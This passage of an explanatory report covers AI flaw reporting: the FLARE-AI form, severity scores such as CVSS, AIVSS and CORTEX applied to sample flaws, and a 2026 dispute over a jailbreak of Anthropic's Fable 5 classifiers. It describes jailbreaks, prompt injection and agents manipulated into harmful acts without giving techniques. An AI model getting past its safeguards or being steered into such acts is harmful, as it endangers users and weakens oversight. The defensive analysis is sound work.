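| CISA | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems for a common form to solve. The first is that people can't find the existing reporting channels. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The second is that organisations accept different kinds of flaw and sort them into incompatible categories, so a report written for one may be hard to adapt for another.

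The third problem is that most forms have no separate fields for the version and route of access, which developers need. The fourth is that recipients don't pass reports on to other organisations, partly because they lack a common format that each other's software can read. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, since this affects what they deal with first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

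The fifth concerns child sexual abuse material. Possessing it can be a crime, so even someone who attaches an AI-generated image as evidence might break the law. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this, although Google has a separate channel for reporting illegal content.

### Who took part

The consultation ran from June to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues list these participants:

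| Group | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 14 | Berkeley, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Princeton, Stanford |
| AI developers | 9 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Incident databases | 6 | AI Incident Database, ARVA (which runs AVID), MIT AI Risk Repository |
| AI safety organisations | 5 | AI Village, Frontier Model Forum, Humane Intelligence, Thorn |
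| Coordination bodies | 4 | CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE |
| Bug bounty platforms | 3 | Bugcrowd, HackerOne |
| Others | 8 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, IBM Research, MLCommons, OECD, Partnership on AI, RAND, UL Research |

Participants saw early versions of the form and said which fields it should include, which should be compulsory and how they wanted to receive reports. Security researchers also used the prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. This exposed problems that a demonstration might have missed: some terms were ambiguous, users couldn't say that they didn't know which model they had used, and there was nowhere to explain an uploaded file.

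None of the 32 organisations is a group of people harmed by an AI system, such as rejected job applicants or wrongly accused benefit claimants, and none represents employers or hospitals that deploy AI. Thorn, which works to protect children from sexual abuse, comes closest to representing affected people. Advice from child safety experts led to some of the most specific rules in the form, which suggests that other affected groups could also have changed the design if someone had represented them.

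The organisations also appear to be based entirely in North America and Europe. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly in those regions and say future work should include others. They add that governments elsewhere have approved some of the frameworks they drew on, which provides "some international validation". This is weak support for the form itself, because a government can endorse the OECD's general approach without anyone in that country having tried to report a flaw in their own language.

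### Short forms and full reports

The main disagreement was between security researchers, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem. Developers also asked for a conversation identifier so that they could find the conversation in their records. The designers settled on six required fields, with more questions appearing only when earlier answers make them relevant. The form also highlights useful optional questions.

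This solution leaves the choice to each reporter. FLARE-AI can collect more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems, but someone in a hurry can still send a report without the details a developer needs. Longpre and colleagues accept that recipients will sometimes have to write back. A developer can't do that if the report is anonymous, and whether to require contact details was another point of disagreement. The first version required them, but the final one makes them optional because people who fear retaliation might otherwise not report at all. The form still explains why contact details help.

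Recipients wanted fixed categories that their software could sort, while reporters wanted room to describe unanticipated problems, so the designers combined menus with free text. The form also had to serve both security experts and ordinary users, so it uses plain labels, defines technical terms and accepts "unknown" as an answer to some questions. Academics had pointed out that an outsider usually can't tell whether a bad answer came from the training data or from the product's hidden instructions.

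Coordination bodies disliked the term "real-world" incident because it didn't clearly separate actual harm from possible harm, so the designers decided to ask whether harm had already occurred. They also changed "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original label sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing.

Child safety experts recommended two reports for sexual abuse material. One would go to the proper authorities with the evidence, and the other would identify the model that produced the material to FLARE-AI's recipients, without including any illegal content. The designers instead chose to block the ordinary submission and direct the reporter to the authorities. This is safer for the reporter, but the developer might not learn promptly that its model can produce such material.

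Security researchers warned that many reports differing only in a few words of a prompt could flood the system. They proposed software that would recognise similar reports, but Longpre and colleagues do not list it among the major changes, so they seem not to have adopted it.

### From three questions to several recipients

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
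2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

A yes to the third question ends the normal process. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. Judging by their names, an existing harm is reported as a "security incident" if there might be an attacker and a "real-world incident" if not. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is reported as a "vulnerability" if someone could exploit it and a "hazard" otherwise.

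The form thus draws a practical distinction between hazards and vulnerabilities that their definitions lack. The question of whether someone might use the flaw deliberately is easy to understand but very broad. An employer who wanted to discriminate could use a biased hiring assistant, so a suspicious reporter might answer yes for almost any flaw.

The form requires six items: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Optional fields include how to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs and when the reporter plans to publish. After the reporter selects a product, the form shows the policies the flaw may violate.

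The designers borrowed most of the form's categories. They took types of harm from AIAAIC and types of flaw from lists of the top ten AI risks published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The code is open source, so an organisation can replace these categories in its own copy.

The finished report is in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information with its meaning and its relation to others, so that software can, for example, connect a model's name to the company that made it. The labels also allow software to convert the report automatically into the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others use. The form suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses which of them get the report. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, and reporters can download the file and send it themselves if they prefer.

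Longpre and colleagues include an example report in which someone copied part of the inner workings of OpenAI models through their public programming interface. It rates the severity as "high" and records that harm has already occurred. But the reporter discovered the problem by testing, and the only damage described is the leak of confidential details about the models. Another researcher could reasonably say that no harm had happened yet and file the same discovery as a vulnerability. The form's opening questions, though simple, therefore don't guarantee that two people will classify a flaw the same way.

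### Filing flaws A, B and C

The three sample flaws would probably produce these reports:

| Flaw | Harm already? | Use by someone with bad intent? | Type of report | Likely recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bug that lets outsiders run commands on the server | No, unless someone has exploited it | Yes | Vulnerability | The software's supplier, CERT/CC |
| B: jailbreak that reveals what a scanner would find | No | Yes | Vulnerability | The model's developer, others with similar models, AVID |
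| C: biased ranking of job applicants | Yes, if applicants have lost interviews | Probably no | Real-world incident | The model's developer, incident databases |

The new form helps little with Flaw A, because the finder could already have reported it to the supplier or CERT/CC. It helps much more with Flaw B, because one report could reach several developers, and a rejection by one would not stop the others from receiving it. But A and B have the same type, even though A could give an attacker control of a server and B reveals almost nothing new. A recipient could tell the difference only from the severity rating and the description.

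How well the form works for flaw C depends on who reports it. An auditor who has compared hundreds of applications can name the product, explain the test and give figures. The rejected applicant can describe what happened to her, but she may not know how to answer the form's first question. She may also have to choose "unknown" for the system, in which case the developer to notify can't be identified from the form. There is also no obvious route to the employer, an ordinary company that could stop using the assistant immediately, because FLARE-AI's recipients are developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases.

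### What recipients still decide for themselves

The participants didn't have to agree on which flaws matter, because FLARE-AI accepts all of them and each recipient can still apply its own rules. Google, for example, can still reject a jailbreak report as out of scope. Participants also didn't have to agree on how to classify flaws, because the form's categories are borrowed and can be replaced.

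A common format was probably the right place to start, because it lets people compare how several companies respond to the same report, even if the companies disagree. But someone else would have to collect those responses, since FLARE-AI does not keep the reports.

The revised design has separate severity ratings for individual and societal harm, as academics requested, but Longpre and colleagues give no criteria for choosing a level, and their example contains only one rating. A reporter who hopes for quick attention has a reason to choose "high", which the developer has an incentive to dispute.

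The form also does not require anyone to respond. The 2024 proposal had a panel that could overrule a developer, and the 2025 proposal had a centre that would set periods of secrecy, but FLARE-AI has neither. This matters most when a report goes to several companies. If one can repair its model in a week and another needs two months, the reporter's planned publication date may suit the first but endanger the second's users. Somebody has to negotiate a common date, and the form can only pass the report to a coordinator who might do so.

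Developers could accept the form without giving up control over their decisions, which may explain why this part of the earlier proposals advanced first. The consultation does not prove that all 32 organisations approved the final design, because each participant answered only some of the questions, the lead researchers made the choices, and their paper reports no vote. Several organisations committed to receive reports, which is better evidence of support.

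Longpre and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The form is a tool for coordination and does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office. Large organisations will find it easier than small ones to connect their software to it. The form does not yet deal well with flaws that spread from one company's model to another's product through retraining or shared data. They also say that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. They leave it to future research to determine whether the form increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed faster.

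### After the launch

At its launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. Zhu and colleagues said they were still working on connections to the others. For most recipients, the demo could prepare a list of addresses and a file to download, but the reporter had to send the file.

The form's most important connection is with VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to handle software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the companies affected. They can also issue CVE identifiers. Some reports will therefore have the human coordinator that the form lacks. Because CERT/CC's expertise is in security, flaws A and B are much more likely to benefit than flaw C.

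*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence expects two difficulties, a flood of reports about minor problems and the need for backing from organisations with enough authority. The DEF CON panel needed two days and a room full of helpers to deal with 200 reports. A successful public website could receive that many in an afternoon, and each recipient would have to sort through its own share.

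Authority might come from the US government. In June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. A government database would make it easier to see which developers leave flaws unfixed, but the duties Knight describes fall on NIST, not on the companies that receive the reports.

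## Severity scores and decision trees

FLARE-AI lets a reporter rate a flaw "high" but gives no criteria for that rating. With a severity score, an assessor instead answers fixed questions about the flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. A team with too many flaws to fix starts with the highest scores. CVSS scores flaws in ordinary software this way, and several groups have tried to adapt it to AI or replace it.

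### Flaw A in CVSS

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the questions used to score a vulnerability into four groups. The Base group covers qualities that stay the same over time and for every user. The Threat group covers what changes over time, such as whether attackers have started to exploit the vulnerability. The Environmental group covers a particular user's setting, and the Supplemental group adds information without changing the score. People usually quote the base score.

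The older version 3.1 is easier to follow by hand. For flaw A, which lets an outsider run commands on the server, an assessor would probably answer as follows.

| Question | Answer for flaw A | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Not very | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
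| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

An eighth question, about scope, is whether the damage spreads to systems under separate security control. Assuming it does not, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the score in three steps:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
2. Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87
3. Base score = 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

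Scores of 9.0 and above are "Critical". If the attacker needed an ordinary user account, the value for privileges would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, which is "High".

Version 4.0 replaced this multiplication with sorting the answers into levels. In code that Debian distributes for the calculation, flaw A falls into the most serious level of the first group because the attack comes over the network and needs neither privileges nor a user's help. Experts compared groups of answers to rank them, and according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), finer adjustments are meant to stay smaller than the uncertainty in those comparisons. Flaw A scores 9.3 in this version.

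Both versions therefore depend on what experts think is severe. NIST (2022) compared scores from the version 3 equation with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS, and found that they differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation summarises its maintainers' judgement well, but NIST did not test whether that judgement matches the harm that vulnerabilities actually cause.

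### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP runs the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) as an open volunteer project. Its leader announced the current version, v0.8, in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system covers agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and act through other software. Its main idea is that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more dangerous. In OWASP's example, a database bug is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, understand it and email the contents to a competitor.

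The assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows plausible ratings for flaw A on a server running a simple customer-service chatbot.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Flaw A, simple chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in critical systems | 0 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools | 0 |
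| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language directly drives actions | 0.5 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0 |
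| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can alter its tools or code | 0 |

The score has two parts:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation validated under real conditions.

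With the default values of 0.97 and 1.00, the uplift for flaw A is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.14, and the final score is 9.4. If the server ran an agent with every factor at 1, the score would be 10.0. The small difference is sensible because an attacker who controls the server can already do almost anything.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation would take flaw A from 9.4 to 6.3, far below that floor. It would lower even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can rate above "Medium". That includes OWASP's example of an agent that an attacker tricks into shutting off a city's water.

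The formula can also rate a minor technical flaw as serious. In another worked example, an attacker gradually changes the goals of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw would do little. This advice may be the most useful part of the system, since a company that deploys an agent can usually restrict it without waiting for the developer.

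The AIVSS score is less useful for deciding what to do first. Under CVSS, three of the ten worked examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. The examples assume no mitigation, so real results should vary more, but a team that runs powerful agents could find most of its list marked Critical.

### Who chose the numbers

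Five people led the work on AIVSS, which OWASP published with several of its other projects and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its ten-member review board includes security chiefs from Stanford and Harvard, a bank's technology risk officer, Anthropic's deputy security chief and two people from NIST. The project dealt with more than 1,000 public comments on the previous version. Security and risk professionals participated broadly, but the board has no member from a consumer or civil rights group.

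There is little evidence for the numbers. OWASP says the 0.67 came from "framework design consensus" and calls it provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. It supports the high default threat multiplier by arguing that many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language and that attackers can automate the rest. All ten factors have equal weight, so a memory that lasts across sessions adds as much to the score as the power to act without approval.

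In a December 2025 survey, contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe of ten risks, closely followed by attacks on critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Yet among the ten worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score, while cascading failures, which contributors ranked near the bottom, score 9.4. The examples describe particular scenarios, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it gives little support for the formula. The ten risks' average ratings were also close together. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks are interdependent, but the averages would also be close if contributors disagreed with each other.

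The choice of formula can affect a severity score more than any fact about the flaw. An earlier version of AIVSS averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, then applied the threat multiplier. Under that version, Flaw A on the simple chatbot would have scored (9.3 + 2.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.5, or Medium, whereas the current version rates it Critical.

### Flaw C and the missing questions

Flaw C, the biased hiring assistant, has no attacker, so an assessor can't sensibly say where the attack comes from, how complex it is or what privileges it needs. The bias also doesn't expose data or stop the service. Under the version 3.1 equations, a flaw with no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0.

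An assessor could argue that a biased ranking is inaccurate and so damages integrity. If they also rated the attack as easy as possible to carry out, a low loss of integrity would produce a score of 5.3 and a high loss 7.5. So flaw C could score 0, 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how the assessor interprets "integrity". None of these scores reflects how many people applied, how large the gap was or whether rejected applicants could appeal.

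AIVSS adds no measure of bias to CVSS. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would score 1.9 in an assistant whose factors add up to 2. Giving the assistant more tools and a longer memory would raise that score even if its rankings became no more unfair. By the same arithmetic, a harmless flaw would score 9.7 in an agent with every factor at 1. OWASP could prevent this by not scoring flaws with a CVSS score of 0, but then flaw C would have no score.

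An early draft of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* did cover discrimination. It had a factor for ethical implications, and a system that consistently produced biased results for certain groups could receive 0.9 out of 1 on one part of that factor. Assessors could also adjust for the importance of societal impact. However, the draft multiplied the ethics factor by eight others, such as resistance to attack and sensitivity of data. If a hiring assistant rated 0.9 for ethics and 0.3 for everything else, the product would be about 0.00006. Including a factor for bias was therefore not enough, because unrelated strengths such as good security could almost cancel it in the AI part of the score.

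### Scores based on recorded incidents

In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) made an early call for new severity scores. They proposed a database of AI vulnerabilities with 15 fields per entry, including the root cause, severity, mitigation and current status. They identified three gaps in CVSS: it gives a fixed score to systems that keep changing, it misses indirect harm such as worse decisions, and it lacks measures for attacks on data and models. They recommended reassessing scores periodically and developing new measures, such as how easily someone could poison a model's training data.

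They left the new score to future research, and their sample entry shows why it is needed. The entry gives a score of 9.0, or Critical, to an attack that reveals whether a record was in a model's training data, but it shows no calculation. The training data is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Microsoft's classification depends on how confidential the leaked information is, so it would probably rate the attack much lower.

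*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to base scores on real incidents. The paper describes sorting more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database by hand into 29 vulnerability groups. The published group counts add up to only 624, and the paper's description of the sorting does not explain the difference.

Each group receives a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact from 1 to 5, based on the kind of harm, who is exposed and the legal consequences. The formula is:

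U = 1 − e^(−k × likelihood × impact)

CORTEX score = 0.35 × U + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × environment + 0.15 × residual risk

The constant k controls how quickly U rises, and a value of 0.12 reproduces the published results. The other five inputs, which run from 0 to 1, describe the setting's sensitivity, the level of oversight, the system's openness to attack, its reach, and the risk left after mitigation. A simulation varies the inputs thousands of times to show how far the score might move, but its designers chose the ranges, so it can't reveal errors in the underlying judgements.

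For a general-purpose chatbot, CORTEX puts flaw A last of the three sample flaws, while CVSS puts it first.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | Closest CORTEX group | CORTEX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bug that lets outsiders run commands on the server | 9.8 | Insecure interfaces | 0.669 |
| B: jailbreak that reveals what a scanner would find | Probably 0 | Prompt injection and manipulation | 0.756 |
| C: biased ranking of job applicants | 0, 5.3 or 7.5 | Discriminatory outcomes | 0.770 |

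Flaw C comes first because discrimination is common in the database and has the maximum impact rating. With the values that Muhammad and colleagues suggest for recruitment software, it would score 0.86, which is an improvement on a score of 0. But flaw B, which gives the attacker no new information, also ranks above a bug that gives an attacker control of the whole server. CORTEX rates the group and the setting, not the individual flaw, so the most trivial jailbreak gets the same likelihood and impact ratings as the most dangerous one. It might help a company decide which kinds of problem to look for, but it is a poor way to rank reports.

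The formula has other questionable features. U levels off at high values of likelihood × impact, although Muhammad and colleagues say the formula makes the worst combinations stand out. Raising likelihood × impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. Companies with audited AI policies also receive higher governance values, which raise their risk scores. A group with a likelihood of 0 still scores 0.438 on the general-purpose chatbot because the other five inputs don't depend on the flaw.

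The incident counts affect only one part of a term that carries 35% of the weight. People chose the impact ratings and every weight, so CORTEX still relies on expert judgement and uses data to supplement it.

More data would not remove the need for judgement, because reporting is uneven. Excessive trust caused by a system's interface, for example, has two recorded cases and is one of the two groups with a likelihood of 0. Someone who trusts a wrong answer because the interface looks authoritative may never discover the mistake, let alone report it. The low count could therefore mean either that this harm is rare or that people seldom notice it.

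OWASP's separate list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models has the same difficulty. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition. For the first time, the project's leaders also checked the experts' vote against incident records. According to the security firm ReversingLabs, they collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection remained first in the ranking even though the records contained relatively few cases of it. In CORTEX's smaller collection, by contrast, prompt injection is among the most frequent groups and has the highest likelihood rating.

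The experts may have overestimated prompt injection, or companies may be keeping cases quiet, as the makers of three AI coding tools did. Prompt injection may also become more common as companies give agents more access. Incident records can be used to check the experts' estimates of harms that people readily notice and report. They are much weaker evidence about hidden harms and disasters that haven't happened yet. Counting incidents also can't show how many lost job interviews are as bad as one stolen database.

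### Arithmetic on ranks

The most basic criticism of these scores is that they come from arithmetic on categories that are only ranked. "High" is worse than "Low", but nobody has measured how much worse. A formula that assigns 0.56 to "High" and 0.22 to "Low" can multiply these values and produce a score that looks like a measurement because it has a decimal place.

OWASP warns that a step from 5 to 6 on the AIVSS scale is not equal to a step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across flaws and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But AIVSS itself adds up ten ranked ratings and multiplies the total. Relying on the broad severity bands also makes their boundaries very important. OWASP's example of a poisoned company database scores 8.9, or High, and changing a single factor from "none" to "partial" would raise it to 9.1, or Critical.

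Two careful assessors could easily differ by that much. The rubric describes the factors as features of the system, yet some worked examples score a factor 0 because it plays no part in the attack. Language and context both receive 0 for this reason in the example about missing logs. An assessor who instead rated a typical agent's abilities might give each a 1, which would raise the score from 8.3 to 9.2 and the rating from High to Critical.

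The weights also contain value judgements that users may not notice. CVSS gives equal weight to confidentiality, integrity and availability in its base score, but a hospital might care far more about keeping its systems running than a leaked staff rota. The Environmental questions let the hospital adjust for this, but only if its staff have time to answer them.

In defence of scores, teams have to choose somehow which flaws to fix first. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* counts 29,065 new CVE records in 2023, up from 18,325 in 2020, and cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Such a team has to leave most of its list until later, and a rough score lets it begin with flaw A instead of a misspelled error message. The score also gives the supplier and customer a shared starting point for debate. This is a good argument for sorting similar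 flaws into broad bands, but a much weaker one for putting server bugs and biased rankings on a single list, because comparing their scores then means treating one kind of harm as more important than the other.

There is evidence that assessors disagree even about flaws in ordinary software. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently for very common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them re-rated the same vulnerabilities later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most users knew about the problems but still considered CVSS useful. The AIVSS survey reported average rankings of risks, which can't show whether two people would give the same flaw the same score. A simple test would have 20 assessors, including some from outside security, independently score the same 30 flaws.

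### From a score to an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees instead of a common numerical score. The Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, introduced it in 2019. Each party answers a few questions in order, and the answers lead to an action. For suppliers and deployers, the four possible actions are to defer the work, do it at the next scheduled update, do it sooner than that, or drop other work and do it immediately.

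The questions depend on the party's role. A supplier considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to them, how much control it gives them and whether it endangers the public. A deployer also considers exploitation, along with whether outsiders can reach its system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how an attack would affect its work and people's safety. A coordinator such as CERT/CC instead decides whether to get involved, based on whether the report is credible, how many suppliers the flaw affects and whether they are responding.

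A hospital that runs the software in flaw A could use a short tree like this one, which simplifies the deployer's questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the server? If not, install the fix at the next scheduled update.
2. If they can, are attackers already exploiting the bug? If so, disconnect the server or fix it immediately.
3. If they are not, could a failure harm patients, or has someone published a working exploit? If either is true, fix it before the next scheduled update. Otherwise, wait for that update.

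Two hospitals could agree on every fact about a bug in a server and still act differently, because one connects the server to the internet and the other keeps it in a closed laboratory. The supplier might need to prepare a fix at once to protect its most exposed customers. A single score would make these differences look like disagreements about severity. Decision trees require the parties to agree only on the facts they share, such as whether an exploit exists, and let each keep its own priorities.

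Trees also contain value judgements, but these are easier to see. A patients' representative may have no opinion on whether a weight should be 0.10 or 0.15, but could object to a branch that lets a hospital delay a repair when patients are at risk. The drawback is that a tree assigns many flaws the same action and doesn't rank them further.

Analysts using the same decision tree can still answer its questions differently. In a small pilot by SSVC's designers, analysts agreed well on whether attackers were exploiting a vulnerability but poorly on its consequences for safety. The same problem could arise with AI vulnerabilities, where the consequences are often the main point of dispute.

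The existing trees also assume an attacker, so the question about exploitation would send flaw C towards the least urgent outcome. Replacing that question would be easier than repairing a formula. The first question in an employer's tree could be whether a test using paired applications had found a gap between ethnic groups, and the second could be whether the assistant rejects people without human review. If both answers were yes, the employer would suspend the assistant. Employers and applicants would still have to agree on how large a gap counts, but they would not have to decide how flaw C compares with a server bug.

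OWASP is working with companies and academics on an SSVC approach for agents, which it intends to be used with AIVSS scores. The order will matter, because if a decision tree begins with the AIVSS band, people using it may never get to the question of who was harmed by a flaw that scores 1.9 because the formula doesn't account for discrimination.

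## The Fable 5 suspension and the jailbreak severity scale

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Neither CVSS nor its AI successors were designed for that. By early July, Anthropic had published a draft scale to measure this, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

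### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and one of its main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests or answers.

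On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak to administration officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

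The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

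Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used a confidential notice telling one company it needs an export licence. He cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model online counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made this argument.

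The procedure let Lutnick act without publicly stating how serious the jailbreak was. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of the House wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

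### Two descriptions of the jailbreak

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

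Anthropic called the same finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, the release of new frontier models would essentially halt.

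Anthropic's account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how someone could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive work.

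The word "routine" slightly understates Amazon's finding, because it included exploit code. In a later list of what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", but classifies finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as "low-risk dual use". By that list, at least part of Amazon's finding was arguably a real failure of the safeguards, even if the attacker gained nothing from it.

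Sacks was therefore concerned with the abilities behind the safeguard, while Anthropic was concerned with the answers that had got past it. Even if those answers revealed little, the same method might also have produced dangerous ones. To find out, someone would have had to try it on Fable 5 with harder requests and compare the results with those of other models.

Little independent evidence on this reached the public. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested Anthropic's models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. In her view, the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. She has experience judging such reports, but Anthropic had given her this one.

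The government may also have had another reason to act. A source told the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, a jailbreak scale would not have resolved the dispute, because the problem would have been who had access to the model.

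### The repair and the return

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for approved organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the model, since it could approve the users of Mythos but not the millions of people using Fable.

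On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. CyberScoop describes this as an agreement with the Commerce Department to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers.

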